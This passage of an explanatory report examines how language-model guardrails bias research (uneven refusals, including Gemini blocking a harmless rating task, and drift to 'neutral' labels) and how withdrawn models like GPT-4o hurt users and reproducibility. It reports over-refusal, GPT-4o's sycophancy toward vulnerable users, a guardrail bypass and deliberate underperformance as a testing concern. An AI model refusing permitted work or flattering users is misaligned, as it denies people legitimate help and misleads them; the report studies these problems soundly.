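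Guardrails interfere even with labelling, where one would expect the least interference because the model only has to recognise hostile text. Playing an extremist or writing an angry post requires the model to produce hostile text, which safety training discourages.

### Refusals as missing data

Suppose a team wants to know how much of a forum's content is hateful. It samples 1,000 posts, of which 400 are hateful and 600 are harmless. A model refuses to label 30% of the hateful posts and 5% of the harmless ones, and labels the rest correctly.

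| | Hateful | Harmless | Share that is hateful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All posts | 400 | 600 | 40% |
| Posts the model refuses | 120 | 30 | 80% |
| Posts the model labels | 280 | 570 | 33% |

If the team drops the posts the model refused to label, it will report that 33% of the posts are hateful instead of 40%. The remaining labels are all correct, so checking them would not reveal the problem. Collecting more posts wouldn't help either, because the model would refuse them at the same rates. Dropping refusals leaves the result unchanged only if the model refuses hateful and harmless posts equally often.

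The team can still work out how far off its estimate might be. If none of the 150 refused posts were hateful, the true share would be 28%, and if all of them were, it would be 43%. The team could publish that range, but it would be better to find the true share by labeling the refused posts by hand.

A change in the guardrail can also look like a change in society. Suppose the provider loosens it a year later, so that the model refuses 5% of both kinds of post. The team will measure 40% and report that hate on the forum has risen by seven percentage points, even though the forum hasn't changed.

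### How often models refuse

Refusal rates depend heavily on the model and the task. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) asked models to repeat 3,121 Wikipedia pages covering 421 social issues, and reran the test every two weeks. GPT-5 refused 1.2% of the time and GPT-4.1 refused 3.9%. DeepSeek's overall rate was under 3%, but it refused about 31% of pages on subjects that are politically sensitive in China, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5. A low overall rate could therefore hide a serious problem for someone who studies Chinese politics.

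Some refusal rates jumped without any announcement from the provider. In the second half of August 2025, GPT-4.1's refusals of pages about Israel's image abroad rose from 20% to 60%. In early September, GPT-5's refusals of pages about abortion rose from zero to 20%. Each topic had at most ten pages, so a few pages could cause a large jump, but Dai and colleagues tested some of the abortion pages further. One was a page that GPT-4.1 had never refused. When they ran it another 100 times, GPT-4.1 refused 75 times. A control page about skilled workers got no refusals in 100 attempts.

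Repeating an encyclopedia page is a different task from labelling a post, and some of these refusals were unrelated to the page's subject. About 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals included length as a reason, but that explanation is unreliable, since the model refused a page on the persecution of Uyghurs as too long after repeating longer pages hundreds of times.

Refusals were also rare in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026), a study of how AI editing affects public opinion. The researchers had nine models improve or draft social media posts on subjects such as abortion and gun control. Refusal rates ranged from 0.07% to 8.89%, and the researchers removed the refusals before their analysis. OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, the only closed model, refused less than 1% of the time for both tasks, so dropping its refusals could shift an overall percentage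 by less than one point.

Refusal rates can be much higher when the material is hateful. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models on rewriting hateful posts without the hate, a task that supports moderation. Their refusal rates ranged from 2.7% to 32.5% and were highest on a dataset that often names social groups. The invented rate of 30% falls within this range, although some of the models, such as GPT-3.5, are old.

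In *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?*, Zhu, Stringfield and colleagues (2026) used models to list the themes in each passage of interviews with 21 Black men who had survived gun violence. They ran two small Llama models on university computers to keep the interviews private, and concluded that the models' guardrails led to "substantial narrative erasure". If the guardrails mainly affected the violent passages, a study that relied on the models would lose much of what the men had said about being attacked.

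A guardrail can also make a model unusable for a study. Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Standards*, collected answers to 100 sensitive statements and needed raters to judge whether pairs of answers were similar and which was more heavily moderated. They planned to use Gemini 2.5 Flash as a rater, but it blocked every attempt, citing safety. GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 completed the ratings. The rating task was harmless, but some of the statements were hateful, which may have triggered the block. A total block does less damage to a study than a partial one because researchers can't miss it.

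The same team found more moderation on the Gemini and ChatGPT websites than through their APIs. With GPT-4o as the rater, 18% of answers from the websites counted as moderated, compared with 9% from Gemini's API and 13% from ChatGPT's. GPT-4o agreed with the human raters about moderation less than half the time, so the exact figures are doubtful, but the team's other automatic classifier also found more moderation on the websites. A study conducted through a website may therefore not match one conducted through the API.

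### Refusals that depend on the group

Uneven refusals are especially damaging to research that compares groups. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (Khorramrouz and Levy, 2025) inserted the names of 41 groups into 800 requests for hostile text, so that the requests differed only in whom they attacked. Across GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B, refusals were most common when the target was Mexicans, transgender people or Jews, and least common when it was Americans, Canadians, French people, men, women or Taoists. GPT-4o showed no significant difference by gender.

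A provider might defend this pattern because hostile text about a persecuted group can do more harm than hostile text about other groups. But a psychologist who needs equally hostile messages about Mexicans and Canadians, to test how readers react, would end up with more messages about one group than the other. Some of the messages would also carry a disclaimer, which could affect how readers react.

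Refusals can be just as uneven when the requests aren't hostile. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) asked three small models about people with mental health conditions, for example how they would feel about renting a room to one. Llama 3.1 refused 43 of 60 requests when the person was North Korean and 20 of 60 when the person was American. When asked what someone should do, such as whether to offer help with housing, it refused 58 of 60 requests about North Koreans and 33 of 60 about Americans. Gemma 3 and Mistral refused none.

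Researchers who test models for bias often delete refusals before scoring the answers. In this study, that would remove the clearest sign of unequal treatment. Including the refusals didn't solve the problem, because the scoring tools that could distinguish biased answers from fair ones counted most refusals as fair. Llama then appeared to treat North Koreans better than it did when refusals were left out.

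### Answers that drift towards neutral

A model can distort a study's results even if it never refuses a request. Rogers and Zhang (2025), in *A bias towards neutrality?*, followed up an earlier study of the war in Ukraine, in which they had collected more than 14,000 posts from the Chinese platform Weibo and used GPT-3.5 to label each one pro-Russian, pro-Ukrainian or neutral. The model labelled most of them neutral, but subject experts who read the posts closely found that most were pro-Russian. One post told of a man who left his wife and children for a Ukrainian refugee. GPT-3.5 labelled it neutral, while the experts read it as one of many stories meant to discredit refugees.

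According to the model's labels, Weibo users were roughly as neutral as the Chinese government says it is, but according to the experts' labels, the platform was spreading Russian propaganda. A paper based on the model's labels would therefore reach very different conclusions from one based on the experts' labels.

Rogers and Zhang then gave the Weibo posts to four open models whose guardrails differed in strength. In a previous test, researchers had asked the models to complete sentences that invited stereotypes, such as "why are older men". Llama 2 had refused most often, followed by Mistral, Qwen and Falcon. All four labelled most of the posts neutral, and the stronger a model's guardrails, the more posts it labelled neutral.

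Four models can be ranked in 24 ways, so the match would happen by chance about 4% of the time. But the differences between the models were small. Falcon had readily completed offensive sentences, so if guardrails caused most of the drift, it should have been much closer to the experts. The experts had also corrected GPT-3.5's labels instead of labelling the posts from scratch, and they knew the context in which the stories circulated. Part of the disagreement may be about whether a one-sided choice of facts counts as taking a side. The instructions defined neutral posts as factual updates that blame nobody, and some of the disputed posts could fit that definition.

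### Errors in opposite directions

*Two Wrongs, No Right* (Kotte, 2026) found a similar drift in English. Three open models, each with about 7 billion parameters, labelled 280 tweets about abortion. Human annotators had labelled 67.5% of the tweets as against abortion, but the models labelled only 27.9% to 43.9% that way, mostly because they classified many of the tweets as taking no position. A researcher who relied on any of the three models would conclude that a minority of these tweets opposed abortion, when about two-thirds did.

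On 500 tweets that might contain hate speech, the same models made very different mistakes.

| Model | Tweets against abortion (true share 67.5%) | Hateful tweets (true share 43.0%) | Hateful tweets missed | Harmless tweets called hateful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | 27.9% | 43.0% | 31.6% | 23.9% |
| Mistral | 43.9% | 75.2% | 5.1% | 60.4% |
| Qwen | 43.9% | 70.6% | 6.5% | 53.3% |

Mistral and Qwen labelled far too many tweets as hateful. Zephyr's total was exactly right, but only because it missed about 68 hateful tweets and wrongly flagged about as many harmless ones. A team that used its labels to study who posted the hateful tweets, or whom they attacked, could still get the wrong answer.

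Other studies also found that models disagree. *MultiSoc-4D* (2026) reports that models labelling Bengali social media posts missed 79.9% of the hateful ones on average and 75% of the sarcastic ones, usually defaulting to labels such as "No" or "Neutral". It warns that this would give researchers "cleansed" data, though the sample contained only 46 hateful posts. Fasching and Lelkes, in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, compared seven systems, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, and found that the choice of system largely determined what counted as hate speech. A researcher who switches models mid-project could therefore see the measured amount of hate speech rise or fall because of the switch.

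### Writing and simulating people with strong opinions

The more recent opinion-steering study shows that models lean to one side in writing as well as labelling. Tsirtsis and colleagues told the models to improve each post while keeping its voice and meaning, then used automatic classifiers to see which side the new version took. When gpt-5.6-luna rewrote posts about feminism, 18.8% of those against it ended up in favour, while only 0.92% of those in favour ended up against. For arguments about gun control, the corresponding figures were 20.8% and 0.55%.

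These flips don't always favour the same political camp. Some may be errors by the classifiers, which were right about 82% of the time on feminism. The team reduced that problem by starting only with posts the classifiers had labelled correctly, but a classifier might still mislabel a politer version of an angry post even if a human reader could tell which side it was on.

A model's political lean could easily spoil an experiment. Suppose a political scientist has a model polish 50 posts for feminism and 50 against it, then tests which ones persuade volunteers. If the model softens the posts against feminism, the posts for it will probably seem more persuasive, and the researcher may conclude that the public favours feminist arguments. The researcher could read every post before the experiment to catch any that the model had changed to the opposite position, but someone would also have to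 rate the strength of the arguments in the rest.

Guardrails can also distort a simulated survey. If 20% of a population would strongly agree with a hostile statement about immigrants, and a model softens half of those answers to "neither agree nor disagree", the survey will show only 10% strongly agreeing. The average opinion might move only a little, but the group that a scholar of extremism studies would appear to be half its real size.

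Some evidence suggests that simulations go wrong in practice. Kotte cites Tjuatja and colleagues (2024), who found that models trained on human feedback often respond to surveys differently from people. Kashif and colleagues cite a study in which Llama 3.1 refused survey questions more often for some personas than for others. But instructions can counteract a model's bias. When Tsirtsis and colleagues told models to take an increasingly conservative viewpoint, the bias in favour of abortion weakened and eventually reversed. This suggests that a model can play a conservative to some extent, though it doesn't show that the simulated conservative has the same opinions as a real one.

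### Is safety training to blame?

The studies by Kotte and by Rogers and Zhang do not establish that safety training caused the errors, because their models differ in design and training data as well as in guardrails. The models are also small or old, and Kotte warns that the error rates may not apply to larger commercial models. A small model may choose "neutral" because it doesn't understand sarcasm or slang.

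The theory is also too flexible. Safety training could plausibly make a model avoid the label "hateful", by discouraging accusations, or overuse it, by encouraging the model to catch hate. Finding either pattern is therefore weak evidence that safety training caused it.

Kotte came closest to an experiment by adding an instruction to the prompt to care about safety, fairness and avoiding harm. Measured opposition to abortion fell from 43.9% to 37.1% with Mistral and from 27.9% to 25.0% with Zephyr, but rose slightly with Qwen. Safety instructions can therefore shift labels in either direction, but they may not have the same effect as training.

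In the figures from Tsirtsis and colleagues, refusals and leaning appear to be partly separate problems. The open model gpt-oss-20b refused to improve 8.89% of posts, more than any other model, but it turned only 17% of anti-feminist posts into pro-feminist ones. Gemma 3 12B refused about 1% of posts but turned 61% of the anti-feminist ones pro-feminist. Tsirtsis and colleagues think the models may lean in similar ways because they learned from much the same internet text. If so, removing the guardrails would leave much of the lean in place.

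A better test would compare two versions of one model, with and without safety training, on the same posts. Experts would label the posts without seeing either version's answers. Providers already make versions without refusal training for people who test models for danger, so they could run this comparison or let outsiders run it.

### Checking against human labels

Whatever the cause, a researcher can measure the error by having people label some of the material. Kotte recommends labeling 50 to 100 examples, with enough from each category, and calculating separately how many hateful posts the model misses and how many harmless ones it flags. Checking only the total would have shown no error for Zephyr.

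If people label 100 posts chosen at random, they can detect the largest errors. The margin of error for a share near 40% is about ten percentage points either way, so this check would reveal Mistral's 75% but often miss the difference between 33% and 40% in the invented example. To get the margin down to three points, people would have to label about 1,000 posts.

The sample also has to include posts that the model refused. If the team in the example drew its sample only from the labelled posts, people would find that 33% were hateful, which would appear to confirm the wrong result. Labelling the refused posts first is a much better use of people's time.

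Once a team knows a model's error rates, it can correct the model's estimate of the share of posts that are hateful. Let *h* be the true share of hateful posts, *m* the share of hateful posts the model misses, and *f* the share of harmless posts it wrongly flags. The share of all posts the model flags, *r*, is then *h* × (1 − *m*) + (1 − *h*) × *f*. Rearranging gives *h* = (*r* − *f*) / (1 − *m* − *f*). For Mistral, that is (0.752 − 0.604) / (1 − 0.051 − 0.604), or 43%, which is the true figure.

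The correction works here because the error rates come from the same tweets. If the team had used a small sample and estimated *f* at 55.4% instead of 60.4%, the corrected share would have been 50%. With only 50 harmless tweets in the sample, the estimate would be off by five points or more about half the time. The worse the model is, the more the formula magnifies such errors.

Baumann and colleagues tested 21 similar remedies. They had 18 models repeat 37 labelling tasks from published social science, then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Even the best models led to the wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses, and small models did so for half. These errors had many causes besides guardrails. With 100 human labels and no model labels, researchers wrongly found an effect in about 10% of the cases where none existed. Mixing human and model labels without a correction raised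 that rate to 30–40%.

Statistical corrections brought false findings down to normal levels, but some made researchers miss many more real effects. Small samples of human labels also miss real effects, so a team has to decide whether a false finding or a missed effect would be worse. Researchers should probably trust a few hundred human labels over 100,000 from a model when announcing a surprising discovery, but they can tolerate more model errors when screening a huge archive for posts to read later.

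Human labelers have to read hateful or distressing material, and they may disagree about what it means. Using the label that several models agree on is not a reliable alternative, because in the Weibo study four models agreed closely with one another and all differed from the experts. Changing the prompt is not a reliable alternative either. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised Mistral's estimate of opposition to abortion from 43.9% to 53.9%, still well short of 67.5%, and lowered Qwen's estimate.

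### Reporting refusals

Reporting refusals takes far less work than labelling posts by hand, and any study could do it. Kashif and colleagues recommend publishing the refusal rate for each group beside the main results. They also recommend counting answers that begin with a disclaimer separately, because these can follow a different pattern. In one of their datasets, disclaimers were more common for Americans, while refusals were more common for North Koreans.

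Refusals are easy to miscount. The team searched for phrases such as "I can't" with a straight apostrophe, but some of Llama's answers used a curly one. Until the team corrected this, the search missed 20 refusals, all about North Koreans, which made the gap between the two nationalities look much smaller, with a ratio of 1.15 instead of 1.76.

Keyword searches also miss cases where a model changes or omits part of a text without flagging it, which Dai and colleagues observed in newer models. Having a second model read the answers can help. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a model judge agreed with human coders in 95 of 100 cases on whether an answer complied with the request. A team should check its own judge against human coders and send at least some requests several times, since a model may refuse a text on one attempt and accept it on the next.

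This lets readers calculate a range like the 28% to 43% in the example, though it doesn't recover the missing answers. Readers can mostly ignore a refusal rate of 2%. If the rate is above 30%, as it was for the model that refused most often in the test of rewriting hateful posts, they should not trust any percentage based only on the remaining answers.

### Open models and research versions

A researcher can use the same version of an open model for a whole project, but open models often have guardrails too. The Llama models in the gun violence project were open, as were the Llama model that refused most questions about North Koreans and all three of Kotte's models. Researchers can alter an open model to make it refuse less, but the result is a new model, so they must check its labels again.

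A provider could instead offer social scientists a hosted version with fewer guardrails. This would help most with violent interviews, hate speech and simulated extremists, where the public version leaves large gaps. But switching off filters may not be enough. Khorramrouz and Levy found that Gemini 1.5 Pro refused more often for some nationalities than for others, whether its adjustable safety filters were on or off. The remaining refusals probably came from the model's training, so a useful research version would need different training as well as fewer filters.

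A research version would also be unsuitable for some studies. A study of how ChatGPT discusses immigration with the public needs the public version, because its guardrails are part of what the study measures. A team that labels old newspaper articles isn't studying the guardrails, so it should use whichever version best matches human labels, which may sometimes be the one with more guardrails.

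## Taking a model away after release

Checking a hosted model against human labels only helps while the researcher can still use that model. The provider may withdraw it halfway through a study, or a month after the results come out. Withdrawing a model can leave people worse off than if the provider had never released it, because they may have spent a year building a study, a business or a daily routine around it.

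Providers encourage people to rely on their models, though they can reply that they promised nobody permanent access. They sell subscriptions for everyday work and offer dated API versions that are meant to stay the same, so that customers' software keeps working. A landowner who invites people to build on a field and later wants it back owes them time to move. By the same reasoning, a provider that releases a model takes on a duty to give notice, reasons and some help with switching. A duty to run every model forever would be much harder to defend, and might make providers release fewer models.

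### Withdrawals since 2022

In November 2022, Meta took down its public demo of Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after users showed that it produced confident nonsense. The demo had been up for three days, so hardly anyone could have come to depend on it. OpenAI's retirement of Codex, a model for writing computer code, did more damage to research. AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models* found 96 computer science papers with "Codex" in their abstracts. It reported that OpenAI gave three days' notice in 2023 before ending support for the model.

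Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee complained in October 2025 after Gemma, Google's family of small open-weight models, invented a sexual misconduct allegation against her, with links that led to error pages or unrelated articles (Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, *Google Pulls Gemma from AI Studio*, 2025). Google then removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where developers try out its models. Google said that people who weren't developers had been asking Gemma factual questions there, which the company had never intended. When VentureBeat asked about existing AI Studio projects that used Gemma, Google did not make clear whether it had saved them.

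OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT twice. When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it immediately retired the older models in the app and moved existing conversations to GPT-5. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed a day later to bring GPT-4o back for paying users. He also promised "plenty of notice" before any future retirement. OpenAI gave 15 days' notice of the second removal, from 29 January to 13 February 2026 (OpenAI, 2026).

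The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was faster still. Anthropic received the government's order at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June. Willison (2026) had a script sending Fable 5 a message every minute, and the first error came at 9:59 pm. According to sources cited in Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026), Anthropic had been given 90 minutes. Fortune (2026) reported that the order even barred Anthropic's foreign employees from the models.

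| Withdrawal | Reason given | Notice | Who lost access | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, October 2025 | Misuse of a developer tool for factual questions | None | AI Studio users | API and downloadable weights |
| GPT-4o, August 2025 | A simpler choice of models | None | All ChatGPT users, though paying users soon got it back | API |
| GPT-4o, February 2026 | Better replacements and little use | 15 days | Paying ChatGPT users | API, until January 2027 |
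| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Government order | Hours | All users, for up to 19 days | Other Claude models |

A researcher who used Gemma lost a convenient website but could keep working with the weights. The Boston team testing health questions on Fable 5 could not do the same when the suspension interrupted its work. The team could have resumed in July, but after Anthropic replaced the biology classifier in August, nobody could finish the same test.

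### Reasons to withdraw a model

A provider that withdraws a model may already know of people it has hurt, whereas a decision to withhold one relies on prediction. Critics called GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Dupré (2026) reports that several lawsuits accuse OpenAI of causing wrongful deaths through the model. Keegan reports in *OpenAI shuttering 4o model due to sycophancy that was hard to control* that a California judge had consolidated 13 lawsuits over harm from ChatGPT by February 2026. These are allegations, and even if courts uphold them all, they won't show how common such harm was. But OpenAI conceded in August 2025 that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency.

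OpenAI retired GPT-4o partly because of the danger, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by To Vima. OpenAI officials said in internal meetings that they had found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain. The company left this out of its public announcement, saying instead that newer models had improved and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure understates the model's importance, because only people paying at least $20 a month could choose it, and they had to pick it from a submenu for every new chat. Even 0.1% could be hundreds of thousands of people.

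If OpenAI thought the model was dangerous, its users and their families had good reason to want to know. The schedule is also hard to reconcile with serious danger, since the model stayed in ChatGPT for another two weeks and in the API for another 11 months. OpenAI could defend the two weeks as time for users to adjust. Casey Fiesler, one of the critics of the Zurich experiment, had pointed out in August 2025 that someone who already relies on a model for life advice may suffer from losing it without warning.

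*Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes people making their own replacements before the February deadline. These versions may lack the protections that OpenAI built into ChatGPT, so retiring the model could have left some of the most attached users less safe.

Legal liability is another reason to withdraw a model. A company that keeps offering a product after learning that it hurts people will find it harder to defend itself in court. Google was already facing a lawsuit from the activist Robby Starbuck, who claimed that its models, including Gemma, had defamed him. But the risk of liability doesn't reliably reflect how much harm a model does, because companies have most to fear from people who can afford lawyers or get a senator's attention.

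Providers probably retire most models because of cost. Anthropic says that the cost and complexity of serving models to the public rise roughly in proportion to the number of models. Keeping an old one for a few enthusiasts uses computers and staff that could serve everyone else. That is a fair reason to retire a model, but only urgent danger or a legal order can justify doing so without warning, and the provider should then at least explain its decision afterwards.

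### How much people relied on GPT-4o

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 social media posts from #Keep4o, the campaign to keep GPT-4o. About 13% showed that the writer depended on the model for work or other practical tasks, 27% showed emotional attachment, and 6% showed both, so about a third showed at least one. People who used it for work had spent a lot of time learning its quirks and building routines around them. Paying customers also objected to losing the right to choose their own tools, and a better replacement would not have resolved that complaint.

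Duchesne and Xu (2025), in *GPT-4o Community Impact Survey*, tried to measure the damage by surveying 645 people, most of them current or former GPT-4o users. Of the users who reported a disability or health condition, 65% called the model a significant or essential aid. Among current users in this group, 90% had looked for a substitute, and 95% of those said no other model could adequately replace GPT-4o. Some autistic respondents said its predictable replies helped them process information and prepare for social situations.

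Duchesne and Xu recruited respondents through the #keep4o hashtag and a Reddit forum for complaints about ChatGPT, and told them their answers would support advocacy and legal analysis. Both researchers belong to the campaign and use GPT-4o as an aid. They disclose all this and warn against applying the results to average ChatGPT users. People harmed by GPT-4o are also less likely to join a campaign to save it, so the survey cannot show whether the model did more good than harm.

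Duchesne and Xu make much too strong a claim when they compare the model's benefit with that of antidepressants. They base it on the finding that people who relied on the model more also reported greater improvement in their lives. Drug trials randomly assign people to a drug or a placebo, but these respondents judged from memory both how much the model had helped and how much better their lives had become, while they were fighting to keep it. Respondents with conditions also reported that their wellbeing fell by about four points out of ten after August 2025, although many of them still had access to GPT-4o. Duchesne and Xu attribute the fall to ChatGPT, which had begun switching sensitive conversations to other models. Anger at OpenAI could also have lowered the scores.

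The survey is still good evidence that some disabled people had come to rely on GPT-4o and expected to struggle without it. Their small number and the fact that they organised are not reasons to dismiss them. But the survey doesn't show what happened when they lost the model for good, because even the follow-up closed a week before the retirement. Reliance can also be a warning sign. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's concern that a model tuned for emotional rapport can lead its users to fight its retirement. A provider can't tell from the strength of the protest whether the model was a useful aid or the object of an unhealthy attachment, and for some people GPT-4o may have been both.

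### Pressure from politicians

Blackburn had a real grievance, since Gemma had generated a false accusation that could ruin a career. She also accused Google of a long history of "targeting, censoring, and smearing conservatives", and her office told VentureBeat that companies should shut models down until they can control them. No current model could meet that standard, because all of them sometimes produce false statements.

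Google's announcement did not mention her letter, so the link between the two is an inference from the timing. If the letter was the cause, the precedent is worrying, because a politician could use the same pressure against a model that produced a true but embarrassing statement. The removal was mild, since it took Gemma away from the casual users most likely to believe a false answer, while developers and researchers kept the API and the weights. Copies that people had already downloaded could still generate the accusation.

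The June order affected far more people, and the two sides disagree about what led to it. Anthropic said that the government's letter gave no details of the danger, and that officials had provided only verbal evidence of a way around Fable 5's guardrails. According to Gizmodo, the White House adviser David Sacks said the government had acted "reluctantly" after Anthropic's chief executive refused to fix the problem. Anthropic's later tests suggested that the bypass exposed few capabilities that other models lacked. Even if Sacks was right about the refusal, customers were not involved in the dispute and had no time to prepare for losing access.

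Six days after the order, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives wrote to the commerce secretary (Members of Congress, 2026). They noted that researchers, businesses and public agencies had come to rely on such models. They asked whether officials had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first, whether unrestricted models had the same ability, and who could decide to restore access. In July, the official in charge of export controls told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order beforehand, and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). A government may need to act within hours in an emergency, but the US government then had nearly three weeks to publish its reasons and the conditions for lifting the order.

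Anthropic shut everyone out because it could not check nationality quickly. A provider that already knew who its users were and where they were located could comply with the next such order by blocking only the people it covered. American researchers would then keep their access while their foreign colleagues lost theirs.

### Why nobody can repeat the study

*Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (Timoneda and Vallejo Vera, 2026) distinguishes three ways of checking a result from a language model. Other fields sometimes swap the terms "replicability" and "reproducibility".

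| Check | Data | Model | Possible after a hosted model's retirement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replicability | Same | Same | No |
| Reproducibility | New | Same | No |
| Robustness | Same | Different | Yes |

Suppose a team uses GPT-4.1 to label 10,000 speeches and finds that 40% are populist. OpenAI will shut that model down in January 2027. A second team then runs the same speeches and prompt through the replacement and gets 48%. The original team may have made a mistake, or the two models may classify populism differently. Without GPT-4.1, the second team can't tell which. AI Snake Oil made the same point about Codex.

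Saved data can rescue part of such a study. If the original team published every speech with its label, other people can label a sample by hand and see which model came closer to their labels. A study of the model's own behaviour can't be rescued this way. For example, Dai and colleagues saw GPT-5 suddenly begin refusing some pages about abortion. OpenAI will shut GPT-5 down on 11 December 2026, and after that nobody will be able to test what set off the refusals.

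Researchers who fine-tuned a hosted model will lose more. When OpenAI shuts down a model, it also shuts down the versions that customers fine-tuned from it. It is also closing self-service fine-tuning to everyone on 6 January 2027. A team that fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on thousands of hand-labelled posts will lose its classifier a week later and won't be able to build another the same way.

Hosted models can also change while they are still available. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) cite a test of whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could recognise prime numbers. Performance changed by as much as 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. Both of those GPT-3.5 versions are no longer available. They write that research on a retired model "expires" along with it.

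Even an unchanged model rarely gives exactly the same answers twice. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera therefore propose counting a replication as successful if it reproduces the same spread of results. In the example, if ten runs of GPT-4.1 had all found between 39% and 41%, chance variation within the old model would be very unlikely to explain the 48%. But only the original team can produce those ten runs, and it has to do so before the shutdown.

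### The argument for open models

Political scientists raised this problem early. Spirling (2023), in *Open generative AI models are a way forward for science*, asked what would happen if another group tried to replicate a study after the company had stopped supporting the technology. He wanted researchers to build open models together so that their work would not depend on "a corporation's favours" (quoted from a repost of the column). Palmer, Smith and Spirling (2024), in *Using proprietary language models in academic research requires explicit justification*, put the burden of proof on anyone who chooses a closed model. In psychology, McLoughlin, Palmer and colleagues (2026), in *Proprietary LLMs impede scientific transparency and reproducibility*, also want researchers to prefer open models and report their methods in a standard way.

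Barrie, Palmer and Spirling tested part of the argument in 2024 by repeating labelling tasks over several months. As Timoneda and Vallejo Vera describe it, the closed models varied more between runs than crowd workers did, while a Llama model on the researchers' own computers varied less. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera also favour open models, but object that the experiment compared several models with a single pool of workers, when several pools might have disagreed more.

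Downloading a model almost completely solves the problem of retirement, because the provider cannot reach the researcher's copy. Michaelov and colleagues still advise researchers to record their hardware and software, which can affect the answers, and to store the model in case its download page disappears. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) recommends starting with small, open models and validating them for the specific task.

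A model's results can be repeatable and still be wrong, because it may make the same mistakes every time. If a hosted model labels speeches much more accurately than any open one, a researcher has a good reason to use it, and can also run an open model on the same speeches so that others can repeat that analysis. A psychologist who studies how GPT-4o affected lonely people needs GPT-4o itself, because the study is about that model.

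### Notice, preservation and access after retirement

OpenAI promises API customers at least six months' notice before it retires generally available models and at least three months for specialised versions. Preview models may get as little as two weeks. OpenAI allows itself to move faster when "safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline", with no minimum notice period. Any provider needs some exception like this, because a government could order it to withdraw a model sooner, but this one lets OpenAI alone decide when it applies.

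OpenAI doesn't always seem to keep to these periods. GPT-5 got six months, but GPT-4.1 and two versions of GPT-4o got three, although they appear to be ordinary models under the policy. OpenAI lists the dates without an explanation. Six months would let most teams finish labelling their data or repeat their main analysis, but it wouldn't help a critic who reads the paper two years later.

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It acknowledges that retiring models restricts research and hurts users who value a particular model, and adds, as its most speculative reason, that models themselves might have interests at stake. Storage costs little and keeps later access possible, but outsiders don't benefit until Anthropic runs the model again, and the promise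 lapses if the company closes. The promise also covers only the weights, so anyone hoping to repeat a study of the public product would need the old classifiers and hidden instructions too. Keeping the weights of a very dangerous model also prolongs the risk that someone steals them.

Anthropic has gone further for one model. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that the company retired Opus 3 in January 2026 but still offers it to paying subscribers, and to API users who ask. It intends to approve requests liberally, but doesn't promise to do the same for other models. OpenAI's offer after the Codex protests was less generous. Researchers had to fill in a form, nobody knew who would qualify, and access would last only "for a limited period of time". Today OpenAI may let some developers pay for dedicated computers to run a model after its shutdown, but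 they have to negotiate with its sales team, which is impractical for a doctoral student.

Research access could cost much less than public access, because researchers can wait. A provider might load each retired model for one week a year and process the requests that had built up. This schedule would be enough to repeat most labelling studies, though it would be useless to someone who wants a companion or a daily assistant.

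Publishing the weights at retirement would remove all dependence on the provider. Two-thirds of the current GPT-4o users in Duchesne and Xu's survey wanted this. Releasing an old coding model like Codex seems to carry little danger, since free models have long since overtaken it, though the provider might still object to revealing its designs. GPT-4o would also add little to what hackers can already download, but it is a harder case because its alleged harm came from the way it talked to vulnerable people. Nobody could withdraw it a third time once its weights were public. Controlled access would let researchers study that harm without making the model available to everyone again.

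## How providers can share models with independent researchers

A provider that gives researchers controlled access to a model, old or new, has to decide how much of the model they can inspect, how long they have, what information it gives them, whether it promises not to punish them, who pays, and what they may publish. Being generous about one of these doesn't make up for being strict about another. For example, three days is too short to learn much, even with full access to the model's internals, and a year of access won't inform anyone outside the company if the researcher may not publish.

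### What deeper access adds

Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels for people who test whether a model has dangerous abilities. The levels combine depth of access, which they sort into black-box, grey-box and white-box, with information and time. Each level includes everything in the previous one.

| Level | What testers get | What they are less likely to miss | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
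| AL1 | Questions and answers, with guardrails removed if needed; the model's written reasoning; versions saved during training; basic facts about training data and guardrails | Abilities that guardrails hide | A tester misuses the unguarded version |
| AL2 | Fine-tuning, word probabilities and the classifiers' responses; how the company ran its own tests | Rare answers, and abilities that appear only after further training | Someone leaks ways around the guardrails or works out parts of the design |
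| AL3 | Full view and control of the model's internal activity; the company's complete test reports; a detailed breakdown of the training data | Behaviour that questions can't bring out, such as deliberate underperformance | Someone reconstructs parts of the model, or even its weights |

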